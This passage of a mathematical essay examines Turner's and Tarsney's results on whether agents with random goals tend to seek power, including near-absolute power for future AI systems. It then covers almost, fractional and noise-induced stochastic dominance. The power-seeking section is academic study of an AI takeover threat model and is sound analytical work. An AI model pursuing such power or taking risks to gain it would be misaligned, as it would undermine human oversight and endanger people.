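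Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only pairwise swaps, but the resulting relation isn't transitive, so it isn't a partial order. Swapping o₁ and o₂ in the original lottery, and then o₁ and o₃ in the result, also gives the rotated lottery. A relation that allows only one set of pairwise swaps at a time therefore treats the original lottery as equal to the intermediate one, and the intermediate one as equal to the rotated one, but does not rank the original against the rotated one.

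Permuted interiority, with the same restriction, is strictly but not absolutely convergent, as Proposition 4 says. The proof finds goals near the borderline, and the up-or-down choice shows why they matter. Suppose going down also offers every lottery close to (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), including one that moves 0.02 from o₃ to o₁. An agent with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 used to go up, for a value of 0.8, but can now get about 0.803 by going down. Goals like this one break the tie, and a random agent is now more likely to go down. An agent that cares only about o₁ will still go up, so convergence is not absolute. (Tarsney illustrates this last point with a choice between two certain outcomes. Their mixtures form a line segment, which has no interior, so the example doesn't work, though the claim is correct.)

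### Excluding one outcome or boosting one

None of the four relations ranks every pair of positions. A numerical score would, and Tarsney considers a natural one, the average over all events of the highest probability that the agent can give each event. But no ranking that covers every pair can be even weakly convergent (Proposition 5).

The proof uses a choice between two options, with n possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent exclude any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/(n + 2), leaving each of the others at 1/(n + 2).

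Suppose an agent is easy to please, with utility 0 for one outcome and 1 for all the others. Excluding the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives (n + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, gets 1/(n − 1) from excluding a bad outcome and 3/(n + 2) from boosting the good one. Boosting is better for this agent whenever there are at least three outcomes.

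A distribution made up only of easy-to-please goals isn't regular, but a mixture that gives it 99% of the weight and spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible goals is. A random agent then chooses exclusion at least 99% of the time. If we use hard-to-please goals instead, it chooses boosting at least 99% of the time. A complete ranking must put one option at least as high as the other, so for one of these two mixtures the agent will usually choose the option that isn't ranked higher.

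With three outcomes of utility 0, m and 1, excluding the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + m)/2, and boosting the best gives (3 + m)/5. Exclusion is better exactly when m is more than 1/3. So the choice depends on how good the middle outcome is compared with the other two, which symmetry doesn't determine.

Less extreme distributions can also reverse the odds. If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two, and a random agent chooses exclusion with probability 2/3. Goals that favour boosting then account for only a fifth of the total difference between the two options. Cubing each utility, which makes high values rarer, lowers the probability of choosing exclusion to about 0.43. Each option then has an average value of exactly 0.35, so a ranking by averages ranks them equally.

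The score based on events ranks exclusion above boosting under all these distributions, because it doesn't use the distribution of goals. With three outcomes, exclusion can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2 and of any pair to 1, while boosting can raise these to 3/5 and 4/5. Averaged over all eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one, the score is about 0.69 for exclusion and 0.65 for boosting.

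Stronger assumptions about goals can settle this comparison. Gallow assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent and that each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. Reflecting every utility around that average then leaves the distribution unchanged, so m is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it. Since exclusion is better for every m above 1/3, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as boosting. But this assumes that agents are equally likely to be easy or hard to please, which doesn't follow from not knowing which outcomes they prefer.

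### Whether the value of power is trivial

Gallow raises a different objection. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then of course it is worth having, but so are birthday candles on the same terms, and nobody would infer that future machines will collect birthday candles. Thorstad similarly objects to POWER on the grounds that agents unsurprisingly want to be in a better position to achieve their goals, and that the goal might be to save the whales.

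Tarsney replies that this kind of power depends on a particular agent's goals, whereas inclusion and interiority compare sets of lotteries without reference to any goal. The results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but they imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. They also provide a single explanation that covers survival, information and resources.

That seems a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't show that the relations apply to many real choices. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help with many goals, but few people try to become one because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. Having more options can itself be a burden, since choosing among them takes time and other people may resent the person who has them. If outcomes include these drawbacks, the position with more options no longer offers every lottery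 that the position with fewer does.

How finely we describe outcomes creates a further difficulty. Gallow argues that real agents face "grand world" decisions, where a full description of an outcome includes which act led to it. For example, an agent may prefer not to take time away from calculating digits of π, whatever it could gain by doing so. Two different acts then never lead to the same outcome, so neither act's set of lotteries can contain the other's, and inclusion doesn't rank them. Both versions of interiority fail too, because every lottery in each set gives zero probability to the other act's outcomes, so neither set has an interior.

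Only permuted inclusion can still rank the two acts. It also works better here than in general, because the two acts have no outcomes in common and we can always relabel the outcomes by swapping pairs. The agent is then strictly more likely to choose the act that offers strictly more, because under some goals the smaller set is slightly better than its copy within the larger set but worse than the larger set's extra lotteries. This agrees with Gallow's finding that random desires bias an agent towards acts that leave it more choices later.

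### Near-absolute power

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can get every possible lottery, so its position goal-by-goal dominates all others. Tarsney argues that the gaps in the ranking matter less for agents with a real chance of approaching absolute power, as some people expect of future AI systems with superhuman abilities.

The argument relies on continuity. Small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in their value, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as the absolute kind. To put numbers on this, suppose an agent can bring about any outcome with probability at least 1 − η, and that its best and worst outcomes have utilities 1 and 0. Its position is worth at least 1 − η to it, and no other position is worth more than 1. If its present position is worth v, it will accept any risk p of ending up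 with the worst outcome as long as

(1 − p)(1 − η) > v.

With η at 0.01, an agent whose present position is worth 0.5 would accept a risk of up to about 49%, but only about 4% if its position were already worth 0.95. Tarsney likewise makes an exception for agents that already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a lot for power. In a world with many powerful agents, much like the present one, nobody can expect to get close to absolute power, so we can conclude relatively little from the argument.

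One person can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by suggesting them, so each has absolute power over the order. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power to get an outcome depends on others lacking the power to prevent it.

A position of near-absolute power doesn't goal-by-goal dominate every other position. The agent with a hundred outcomes has near-absolute power, with η at 0.01, but its position is unranked against one that offers only the hundredth outcome. This is because goal-by-goal dominance allows no loss, and the agent can lose up to 0.01 by being in the first position instead of the second.

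## Almost stochastic dominance

An option can fail to dominate another because of a loss that is tiny compared with its advantages. This happened to the agent with a hundred outcomes, and to the lottery with a 99% chance of a million dollars, which does not dominate a guaranteed dollar. In 2002, Leshno and Levy proposed a relaxation for lotteries, called almost stochastic dominance, in which a ranking holds if a small enough share of the difference between the two lotteries goes against it.

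### The violation ratio

Suppose we want to rank F above G. FSD requires that F's curve is never above G's. Let V be the area between the curves where F's is higher, which is the violation area, and let P be the area between them where G's is higher. The violation ratio is

ε* = V/(V + P).

F dominates G by ε-almost FSD if ε* is at most ε, a tolerance between 0 and 1/2 chosen in advance. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) warns that the literature does not clearly distinguish the ratio ε* from the tolerance ε. The ratio depends only on the two lotteries, whereas the tolerance is a decision about which ratios to accept.

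We can also compute the ratio by lining people up, as with the 100 patients earlier, and moving each person from their place in G's line to the same place in F's. V is then the total loss of those who end up worse off, and P is the total gain of the others, each divided by the number of people.

If 100 people each hold one dollar and exchange it for the million-dollar lottery, one of them loses a dollar and 99 gain $999,999 each. The violation ratio is

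1/(1 + 99 × 999,999) = 1/98,999,902,

or about one in a hundred million. The choice between surgery and no surgery is much closer. Out of 100 patients, 4 lose 4.7 years each and 96 gain 0.3 years each, so the losses come to 18.8 years and the gains to 28.8. The ratio is about 0.39. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lottery dominates the dollar but the treatments remain unranked, which seems right, since reasonable patients disagree about the surgery.

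V is also the least area by which F's curve must change for F to dominate G by FSD. Replacing F's curve with the lower of the two curves at every point removes this area, and any smaller change would leave F's curve above G's somewhere. Leshno and Levy prove a similar result in which the altered lottery must keep F's average, so the change must be twice as large.

### Who has to agree

Each tolerance corresponds to a limit on how unevenly a person may value extra units. Let m be the lowest slope of a utility function and M the highest. Leshno and Levy's class contains every non-decreasing utility function for which

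M ≤ (1/ε − 1)m.

With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, no dollar may be worth more than nine times any other. They prove that F dominates G by ε-almost FSD exactly when everyone in this class ranks F at least as high as G.

The proof starts from the integral formula, in which the slope u′(t) weights the difference G(t) − F(t). The part of the integral that favours F is at least mP, since every weight is at least m. The part that favours G is at most MV. Therefore

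E_F u − E_G u ≥ mP − MV ≥ m[P − (1/ε − 1)V].

If the violation ratio is at most ε, then V ≤ ε(V + P), which rearranges to (1/ε − 1)V ≤ P. So P − (1/ε − 1)V can't be negative, and everyone in the class ranks F at least as high as G.

For the other direction, suppose the violation ratio is greater than ε, so that (1/ε − 1)V is greater than P. Take a utility function with slope 1/ε − 1 wherever F's curve is the higher one and slope 1 everywhere else. This is the worst function the class allows, because it gives the most weight to the violation and the least to everything else. Its expected utility is higher under G, since

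E_F u − E_G u = P − (1/ε − 1)V < 0.

The function has corners where the slope changes, but we can round them off without reversing the preference. The argument requires only that the weights vary within a limit, so we can adapt it to weights on goals instead of on amounts of money.

In the million-dollar example, the ranking holds up to a factor of 98,999,901, the 99 million found earlier. Someone with logarithmic utility and only two cents of other money is within this limit, since the value of a dollar then varies by a factor of about 50 million. With no other money, the same person would be outside the limit, because the slope of their utility function grows without bound near zero, and they would take the certain dollar.

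The theorem guarantees that everyone in the class agrees with the ranking, but some people outside it agree too. The square root function, for example, also becomes infinitely steep at zero, so the class excludes it at every tolerance. Yet a person with this utility function prefers the lottery, which has an expected utility of 990, to the dollar, which has a utility of 1.

It also follows that almost-FSD at a fixed tolerance is a partial order, since it ranks exactly the pairs on which everyone in one class agrees. This would be hard to see from the areas alone.

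### From near-unanimity to expected value

As ε approaches 0, the limit on slopes grows without bound and almost-FSD becomes FSD. If F's curve is above G's over any stretch, the violation ratio is positive, and F does not dominate G at any tolerance below that ratio. So F dominates G at every positive tolerance only if it dominates G by FSD.

As ε approaches 1/2, the limit approaches 1. Only people who value every unit equally remain in the class, and they choose by expected value. The areas give the same result. P − V is F's average minus the other average, so the violation ratio is below 1/2 exactly when F has the higher average.

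If we swap the two lotteries, V and P change places and the ratio becomes 1 − ε*. At most one of two different lotteries can therefore have a ratio below 1/2, and one always does unless their averages are equal. *Almost Dominance* (Song and Sun, 2025) proves the corresponding result about swapping for comparisons of income inequality.

Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Almost Stochastic Dominance and Moments*, state that almost-FSD is equivalent to having a higher average. That is true only if we can choose the tolerance after seeing the two lotteries. Surgery has the higher average but does not dominate at a fixed tolerance of 0.1. Guo, Wong and Zhu recognise that few people would want a tiny difference in averages to settle a choice, and recommend a tolerance well below 1/2. Leshno and Levy regard the tolerance as subjective and suggest experiments to find a suitable one.

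### Stocks and bonds over long periods

Leshno and Levy apply their method to an old dispute about investment. Financial advisers often recommend stocks to people who won't need their money for decades, on the grounds that good and bad years tend to cancel out. The economist Paul Samuelson denied that holding stocks for long enough makes them the better choice for everyone.

In Leshno and Levy's example, stocks have a higher average return than bonds but a lower worst return, and returns in different periods are independent. The worst possible result is lower for stocks however long they are held, so stocks never dominate bonds by FSD, but the violation ratio falls quickly as the holding period grows.

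| Periods | Violation ratio | Highest slope allowed, as a multiple of the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 199 |
| 50 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.9 million |

The first two columns are from Leshno and Levy, and the third follows from the second. The values don't quite match the returns printed with the example, in which stocks return 5% with probability 0.1 and 12% otherwise, and bonds return 7% with probability 0.4 and 9% otherwise. These returns give a ratio of about 0.057 after one period and 0.006 after two, which is the same trend.

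Leshno and Levy conclude that most long-term investors would prefer stocks to bonds, and that this majority grows as the horizon lengthens. Samuelson's argument concerns investors whose utility is a power of their wealth, such as the square root. When returns are independent, the expected square root of wealth after n periods is the one-period value raised to the nth power. An investor of this kind who prefers bonds for one period therefore prefers them for fifty. Leshno and Levy accept the mathematics but call such an investor's utility function extreme, which they concede is a rather subjective judgement.

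I think the falling ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the range of possible wealth also grows with the horizon.

Suppose that in each period stocks either double or halve an investor's money, with equal probability, while bonds pay a certain 10%. After 50 periods, stocks have multiplied the money by about 70,000 on average and bonds by about 117, and the violation ratio is below 0.002. Yet stocks have only about a 16% chance of beating bonds, because their average comes mostly from rare, enormous gains.

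An investor with logarithmic utility prefers bonds in this example at every horizon. The value of an extra dollar to this investor varies by a factor of 4 across the possible results over one period, and by a factor of 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, over fifty periods. The limit that the violation ratio implies for this factor also rises, but only from 1.5 to somewhat under a thousand. So a lower ratio at a longer horizon doesn't imply that more of the same investors agree.

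Market prices give Samuelson some support. *On the Risk of Stocks in the Long Run* (Bodie, 1995) shows that insuring stocks against earning less than the risk-free interest rate costs more as the horizon lengthens, even if returns tend to revert to their long-run average. *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* (The Economist, 2018) makes the same point about options that protect against falling stocks, but adds that the horizon does matter in some circumstances. *Ok I was wrong about Paul Samuelson* (2023) lists a 1991 chapter in which Samuelson considered long-run risk tolerance in one such case, when stock returns revert to their average and so are not independent across periods.

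### The error at second order

Leshno and Levy also defined almost-SSD, for risk-averse people. They require the highest value of −u″, the rate at which the slope of the utility function u falls, to be at most 1/ε − 1 times its lowest. They claimed that almost-SSD holds exactly when everyone with such a utility function agrees on the ranking, but *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample.

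Leshno and Levy's definition of almost second-order dominance measures the wrong area. In the second-order formula, −u″ weights the running total D, but their definition uses the area between F and G and counts as a violation only the part where F's curve is higher and D is negative. It therefore leaves out any stretch where D is still negative after the curves have crossed back.

In the counterexample, F pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 otherwise, and G pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. D rises to 1/4 at 2, falls to −1/4 at 3, and returns to 1/4 at 5. It is negative between 2.5 and 4, but Leshno and Levy's definition counts only the stretch from 2.5 to 3. The area between the curves there is 1/4, out of a total of 5/4, so the ratio is 1/5. Everyone whose −u″ varies by a factor of at most 4 should then prefer F.

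Now take someone whose −u″ is 4 between 2.5 and 4 and 1 everywhere else, and whose utility function has slope 1 at the top. The areas under D are 3/16 before the negative stretch, −3/16 within it and 1/8 after it, and F's average is higher by 1/4. The second-order formula gives

E_F u − E_G u = 1/4 + 3/16 − 4 × 3/16 + 1/8 = −3/16,

so this person prefers G.

Tzeng and colleagues keep the class of utility functions and change the area. Their violation ratio is the area between D and zero where D is negative, divided by the total area between D and zero. They also require F's average to be at least as high as G's. For the same two lotteries, the ratio is 3/16 divided by 1/2, or 3/8. The proof for almost-FSD works with D in place of G − F and −u″ in place of u′. The formula has one extra term, u′(b)D(b), which is never negative because of the requirement on averages.

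The corrected definition can settle cases where one awkward utility function blocks SSD, as with the two lotteries with an average of 3 compared by variance earlier. The person who preferred the higher-variance lottery had a utility function whose slope dropped suddenly. The definition excludes such functions because all their curvature is concentrated at one point. The lower-variance lottery dominates by almost-SSD at any tolerance above about 0.05.

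### Losing the link between the orders

FSD implies SSD, but *A Note on Almost Stochastic Dominance* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) shows that almost-FSD does not imply almost-SSD under the corrected definition. In its example, F gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and G gives 1/3 for certain. At first order, the violation area is 1/6 and the remaining area is 1/3. The violation is therefore 1/3 of the total area, and F dominates G at a tolerance of 1/3. At second order, D is negative up to 2/3, with an area of 1/18, and positive from there to 1, with an area of 1/36. The violation is now 2/3 of the total area, so F does not dominate G by almost-SSD at any permitted tolerance.

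A person with utility 2x − x² shows why. The slope falls from 2 to 0 at a constant rate, so the function belongs to the second-order class at every tolerance. But it doesn't belong to the first-order class at any tolerance, because its lowest slope is zero. This person prefers the certain 1/3, with a utility of about 0.56, to the even chance of 0 or 1, with an expected utility of 0.5. Limiting only the curvature therefore admits people whom the first-order limit excludes.

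Under Leshno and Levy's original definition, almost-FSD does imply almost second-order dominance, because the second-order violation area is always part of the first-order one and both are divided by the same total area. So the choice in 2013 was between a definition that matched a class of people and one that followed from almost-FSD.

Luo, Chen and Jaillet (2024), in *Portfolio Optimization Based on Almost Second-degree Stochastic Dominance*, report the criticism that limiting curvature admits every quadratic utility function but may exclude logarithmic ones when wealth varies widely. For example, between $10,000 and $1 million, the slope of logarithmic utility varies by a factor of 100 and its curvature by a factor of 10,000. When they used the corrected definition to choose among 49 industry portfolios, their choices generally had higher average returns on later data than those made using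 SSD or mean-variance analysis, but also more risk.

The second-order ratio also depends on the range over which we define utility. If we raise the upper limit in Guo and colleagues' example from 1 to 2, neither lottery changes, but D stays at 1/6 between 1 and 2. The positive area grows from 1/36 to 7/36 and the ratio drops from 2/3 to 2/9, so F now dominates G. The first-order ratio doesn't change, because the two curves coincide beyond 1. If the range has no upper limit and the averages differ, the area under D is infinite, which is why Baíllo and colleagues require bounded outcomes or equal averages at second order.

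### Limiting slope as well as curvature

*Generalized almost stochastic dominance* (Tsetlin, Winkler and colleagues, 2015) restores the link between almost-FSD and almost-SSD by using two tolerances, ε₁ for the slope and ε₂ for the curvature. Everyone in its almost-SSD class also belongs to the almost-FSD class with tolerance ε₁, so almost-FSD at ε₁ implies this version of almost-SSD. This version also ranks one option above another exactly when everyone in its class agrees. However, it requires choosing a second tolerance, and its condition usually has to be checked numerically, according to *Revisiting generalized almost stochastic dominance* (Chang, Liu and Hung, 2018).

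The condition becomes simple when ε₂ is 0, which leaves the curvature unlimited. The worst utility function then has the highest permitted slope up to some amount x and the lowest beyond it. If the lowest slope is 1, the difference in expected utility is

D(b) + (1/ε₁ − 2)D(x).

F therefore dominates G exactly when F's average is at least as high as G's and D never falls below zero by more than ε₁/(1 − 2ε₁) times the difference between the two averages. The following table gives the smallest sufficient tolerance under each definition for three pairs of lotteries.

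| F against G | Almost-FSD | Original almost-SSD | Corrected almost-SSD | Risk-averse with limited slope (ε₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 5 against 1 or 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.33 |
| 0 or 1 against a sure 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | none below 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 9, 15, 30 or 1,000,000 against 5, 20, 25 or 30 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The tolerance in the last column is never higher than the almost-FSD tolerance, as the link requires. For the third pair, the assumption of risk aversion lowers the tolerance from about five in a million to one in a million, because the gain from the better worst outcome offsets most of the later shortfall. The corrected almost-SSD gives a far smaller tolerance for that pair, but it limits curvature instead of slope, so the two tolerances are not on the same scale.

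Chang and colleagues object that Tsetlin and colleagues start from utility functions, which nobody can observe directly, instead of from areas between distributions. They return to Leshno and Levy's violation area and limit only the slope of concave functions. They claim both the match with a class and the link to almost-FSD, but their proof of the match uses a function whose slope rises partway, so it is not concave. Their condition is also stricter than necessary, because it adds up separate stretches where D falls below zero, while only the lowest point matters for this class. The condition guarantees that everyone in the class agrees, but it can miss some pairs on which everyone agrees.

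Luo and Tan (2020), in *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers*, limit absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, which is the proportional rate at which the slope of u falls. Their condition has a simple formula, and the two lotteries' means and variances can be enough to establish dominance. Whether almost-FSD implies that people within this limit agree depends on the range of outcomes. If absolute risk aversion is at most R, the slope can fall by a factor of at most e^(R(b − a)) between the lowest outcome, a, and the highest, b. If R is 0.00001 per dollar and outcomes span $100,000, this factor is about 2.7, so almost-FSD at a tolerance of 0.26 is enough. If they span $1 million, the factor is about 22,000, and the tolerance has to be below about 0.00005.

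## Fractional dominance and the effect of background noise

Almost-FSD leaves out people whose utility function is much steeper in some places than in others, whether the steepness rises or falls. Fractional dominance limits only how much the steepness can rise, so it covers people who are mostly cautious but like some gambles. A different approach considers the other risks that people already face, without explicitly limiting their tastes. These risks can make one lottery dominate another when it otherwise wouldn't.

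### Between FSD and SSD

SSD covers only risk-averse people. Müller, Scarsini and colleagues (2017), in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*, point out that people may dislike most risks without being able to say that they would dislike every one. Someone who has $2 and needs $3 for the bus home might well gamble. Their rule therefore lets the slope of the utility function rise, but only so far:

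k·u′(y) ≤ u′(x) whenever x is below y.

The number k is between 0 and 1. An extra dollar can be worth at most 1/k times as much as an extra dollar at any lower amount. If k is 1, an extra dollar can't be worth more than it is at a lower amount, and the rule is SSD. If k is 0, there is no limit and the rule is FSD.

To test for dominance, let P(x) be the area up to x where G's curve is the higher one, and V(x) the area up to x where F's is. F dominates G exactly when

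V(x) ≤ k·P(x) for every x.

For example, F is a certain $2 and G is an even chance of $0 or $3. G's curve is higher by 1/2 between 0 and 2, an area of 1. F's is higher by 1/2 between 2 and 3, an area of 1/2. So the certain $2 dominates if k is at least 1/2. Someone whose utility function has a slope of 1 up to $2 and 2 beyond it is indifferent, since the certain $2 has a utility of 2 and the gamble gives an even chance of 0 or 4. If the slope more than doubles at $2, the person prefers the gamble.

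The proof uses the lowest slope found at or below each amount t. Call it w(t). It never rises, and for everyone in the class u′(t) lies between w(t) and w(t)/k. Giving the favourable areas the smaller weight and the violations the larger one yields

E_F u − E_G u ≥ (1/k) ∫ w(t) d[k·P(t) − V(t)].

The bracket starts at zero, and if the test holds, it never becomes negative. Because w never increases, integration by parts then shows that the integral isn't negative either. If the test fails at some x, G is preferred by a person whose utility function has slope k where G's curve is higher, 1 where F's is higher, and 0 beyond x. Azmoodeh and Hür (2023) use functions of this shape in *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance*.

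We can also get from G to F by moving probability. In the example, half the probability moves up from $0 to $2 and the other half moves down from $3 to $2, so the loss is half as large as the gain and occurs at higher payoffs. *Further properties of fractional stochastic dominance* (Mao, Wu and Hu, 2022) restates the result that if F dominates G and both lotteries have finitely many outcomes, a series of such steps, each with a loss k times its gain, turns G into F or into a lottery that F dominates by FSD.

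They also show that fractional dominance implies almost-FSD. Applying the test at the highest outcome bounds the violation ratio by k/(1 + k), so F dominates by almost-FSD at that tolerance. The reverse doesn't hold, because fractional dominance requires gains at lower outcomes to cover every loss. The lottery with a 99% chance of a million dollars has its only loss at the bottom, so it doesn't dominate the certain dollar for any k.

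Fractional dominance never ranks a pair that SSD leaves unranked, but it measures how much liking for risk a second-order ranking can withstand. The ranking of the treatment that gives two or four years of life over the one that gives one or five can withstand none, because the two areas are equal and k has to be 1. Azmoodeh and Hür note that this happens whenever two different lotteries have the same average. They let k rise with the outcome instead. A limit that is 0 up to four years and climbs steadily to 1 at five would rank the treatments. But they also prove that limits of this kind, taken together, recover every pair that SSD ranks, so a limit chosen to suit a particular pair proves little.

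### Limiting the rate instead

Huang, Tzeng and Zhao (2020), in *Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance*, put a negative lower bound on absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′. If the bound is −λ, the slope of u can grow at a proportional rate of at most λ, so it can grow by a factor of at most e^(λ(y − x)) between x and y. The people who satisfy this bound are those at least as risk-averse as someone with utility e^(λx).

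Every utility function in this class is a non-decreasing concave function of e^(λx). F therefore dominates G exactly when SSD ranks them that way after we replace each outcome x with e^(λx), as Mao and Wang (2022) explain in *Fractional Stochastic Dominance in Rank-dependent Utility and Cumulative Prospect Theory*. For the certain $2 against $0 or $3, this requires

e^(2λ) ≥ (1 + e^(3λ))/2,

which holds as long as the slope grows by no more than about 62% per dollar.

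If we double all the payoffs, the largest allowable growth drops to about 27% per dollar, while the smallest k is still 1/2. So the bound λ means little without its units. Mao and Wang compare the S&P 500 in 2005 and 2008, using a parameter c equal to 1/(1 + λ). The smallest c for which 2005 dominates is 0.12 with logarithmic returns and 0.99 with daily changes in index points. The smallest k is 0.69 with logarithmic returns and 0.67 with index points. They say it isn't clear what to conclude from the values of c.

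### Which rankings survive another risk

An investor may also have an uncertain income, which adds to the return on an investment, or hold the investment in a foreign currency, whose exchange rate multiplies the return. In their work on invariance laws, Mao and colleagues choose between rules by asking whether a ranking still holds under a bounded risk of either kind that is independent of both lotteries. They also ask whether a failure to dominate persists under such a risk, but only for pairs of lotteries whose curves cross once.

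Each rule limits how much the slope can rise between a lower amount x and a higher amount y. The power rule in the table applies only to positive outcomes and bounds relative risk aversion, −xu″/u′.

| Rule | Largest rise in slope, as a factor | Dominance survives | Failure to dominate survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (Müller and colleagues) | 1/k | Adding and multiplying | Neither |
| Exponential (Huang and colleagues) | e^(λ(y − x)) | Adding | Adding |
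| Power | (y/x)^λ | Multiplying | Multiplying |

Mao and colleagues prove that, among rules with a continuous and finite limit, each of these is the only kind with the properties in its row. This is partly because the limit can depend only on the distance between x and y if adding a fixed sum to both lotteries must preserve dominance, and only on their ratio if rescaling must preserve it. A limit that meets both conditions must therefore be constant.

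But the constant rule doesn't preserve failures to dominate. With k at 3/8, the certain $2 doesn't dominate the even chance of $0 or $3, because that would require k to be at least 1/2. Adding an independent coin toss that pays $0 or $1 to both options turns the first into an even chance of $2 or $3, and the second into an equal chance of $0, $1, $3 or $4. P falls from 1 to 3/4 and V from 1/2 to 1/4. V is now a third of P, which is below 3/8, so the first option dominates. Therefore, no rule strictly between FSD and SSD can keep all four properties.

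The exponential rule avoids this. If F's curve starts lower and crosses G's once, dominance depends only on whether the expected value of e^(λx) is at least as high under F. Adding an independent risk multiplies both expected values by the same number, so their order stays the same. The power rule works the same way when the risk is multiplied instead of added. *Asymptotic fractional-order stochastic dominance with bounded relative risk aversion* (2026) shows that, under the power rule, one long-term investment can't dominate another if its logarithmic returns are more variable. Stocks that vary more than bonds therefore don't dominate them by this rule, which supports Samuelson in the dispute over long-term investment.

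Mao and colleagues tried the rules on 871 American value funds, using monthly returns from 2014 to 2024. A return is the ratio of one month's price to the previous month's. In each cell below, the first number is how many funds dominate the Dow Jones index, and the second is how many the index dominates. The added risk is 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and the multiplier is 1, 1.2 or 1.4, with equal chances.

| Rule | No other risk | Added risk | Multiplied risk |
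|---|---|---|---|
| FSD | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Constant, k = 1/2 | 0 / 160 | 5 / 261 | 2 / 202 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 17 / 432 | 17 / 452 | 14 / 417 |
| Power, λ = 1 | 17 / 432 | 18 / 459 | 17 / 445 |
| SSD | 19 / 507 | 19 / 536 | 20 / 515 |

I don't think the counts for the three middle rules are comparable, although Mao and colleagues treat the rules as equally far between FSD and SSD. Between a 20% loss and a 20% gain, the slope can rise by a factor of only about 1.5 under the exponential and power rules, but by a factor of 2 under the constant rule. That probably explains why the exponential and power rules give the same counts when there are no other risks, and why both are close to SSD.

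When investors face another risk, the results change most under the constant rule, with the index dominating 101 more funds. The results don't change under FSD, but 166 of the funds had a higher average return than the index, and each would dominate it by FSD if the added risk were of the right kind.

### A higher average is enough

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if two lotteries F and G have finite averages and F's is higher, there is some random amount Z, independent of both, such that F + Z dominates G + Z by FSD. Z is background noise, such as uncertainty about the value of one's house. Adding more independent noise to Z never undoes the dominance. Conversely, no such noise can make a lottery dominate a different one with an equal or higher average.

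An example from Mao and colleagues shows how this can happen. F pays 1, 2 or 5 and G pays 0, 3 or 4, each with equal chances. F has the higher average, 8/3 against 7/3, but doesn't dominate by FSD because it is more likely to pay 2 or less. The example then adds a coin toss that pays 0 or 2.

- F + Z pays 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7.
- G + Z pays 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6.

All six outcomes in each row are equally likely, and each outcome in the first row is at least as high as the one below it. So F + Z dominates by FSD.

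The difference G − F is 1/3 between 0 and 1, −1/3 between 2 and 3, and 1/3 between 4 and 5. Adding the coin toss averages this pattern with a copy shifted 2 to the right. The positive and negative parts cancel between 2 and 3 and between 4 and 5, leaving 1/6 between 0 and 1 and 1/6 between 6 and 7. The total area is still 1/3 because it equals the difference in averages, which independent noise can't change.

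Pomatto and colleagues extend the theorem to a list of lotteries with finite moments and different averages, and show that a single noise can put them all in order of their averages. When two averages are equal, enough noise makes the lottery with the lower variance dominate by SSD. For example, the lottery that pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 would dominate the one that pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 once enough noise is added. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends the approach to orders above the second.

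### How much noise, and what kind

Adding the coin toss makes F dominate in the small example because F's worst and best outcomes are both better than the alternative's. Bounded noise can't change either comparison. The million-dollar lottery has a lower worst outcome than the certain dollar, so bounded noise can't make the lottery dominate.

Normally distributed noise doesn't work there either, however large it is. For an amount s far below zero, a person with the lottery ends up with s or less almost exclusively when the prize fails to arrive and the noise is at most s. A person with the certain dollar ends up there only when the noise is at most s − 1. Dominance therefore requires the probability of noise below s − 1 to be at least a hundredth of the probability of noise below s. The tail of a normal distribution eventually falls faster than that, but with a standard deviation of $1,000,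 this happens only about $4.6 million below zero, or 4,600 standard deviations out.

Noise with thicker tails meets the condition easily. Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), which falls by the same factor for each additional dollar away from zero. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 31 cents is enough to make the lottery dominate the dollar.

We can find a sufficient amount of Laplace noise for any two bounded lotteries by reusing the proof for almost-FSD. If f is the density of the noise, the difference between the two curves at s after adding it is

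∫ [G(t) − F(t)] f(s − t) dt.

This is the integral formula for expected utility with f(s − t) in place of the slope u′(t). It can't be negative if f varies by a factor of at most 1/ε* − 1 over the range where the curves differ, where ε* is the violation ratio. Over a range of width w, the Laplace density varies by at most e^(w/b), so it is enough that

b ≥ w / ln(1/ε* − 1).

Such a b exists whenever F has the higher average, because ε* is then below 1/2. Pomatto and colleagues use a different proof, which also covers unbounded lotteries. Their noise is normal most of the time, with occasional extra shocks that thicken the tails. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, compared with not playing, their noise has a standard deviation of $3,525, while the formula above gives about $171. Noise very close to normal can be enough, but much less noise is needed if its tails are thick throughout.

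Pomatto and colleagues also construct a single noise, with a standard deviation of at most $3,000, that works for every pair of lotteries that pay between −$10 and $10 and whose averages differ by at least $1.

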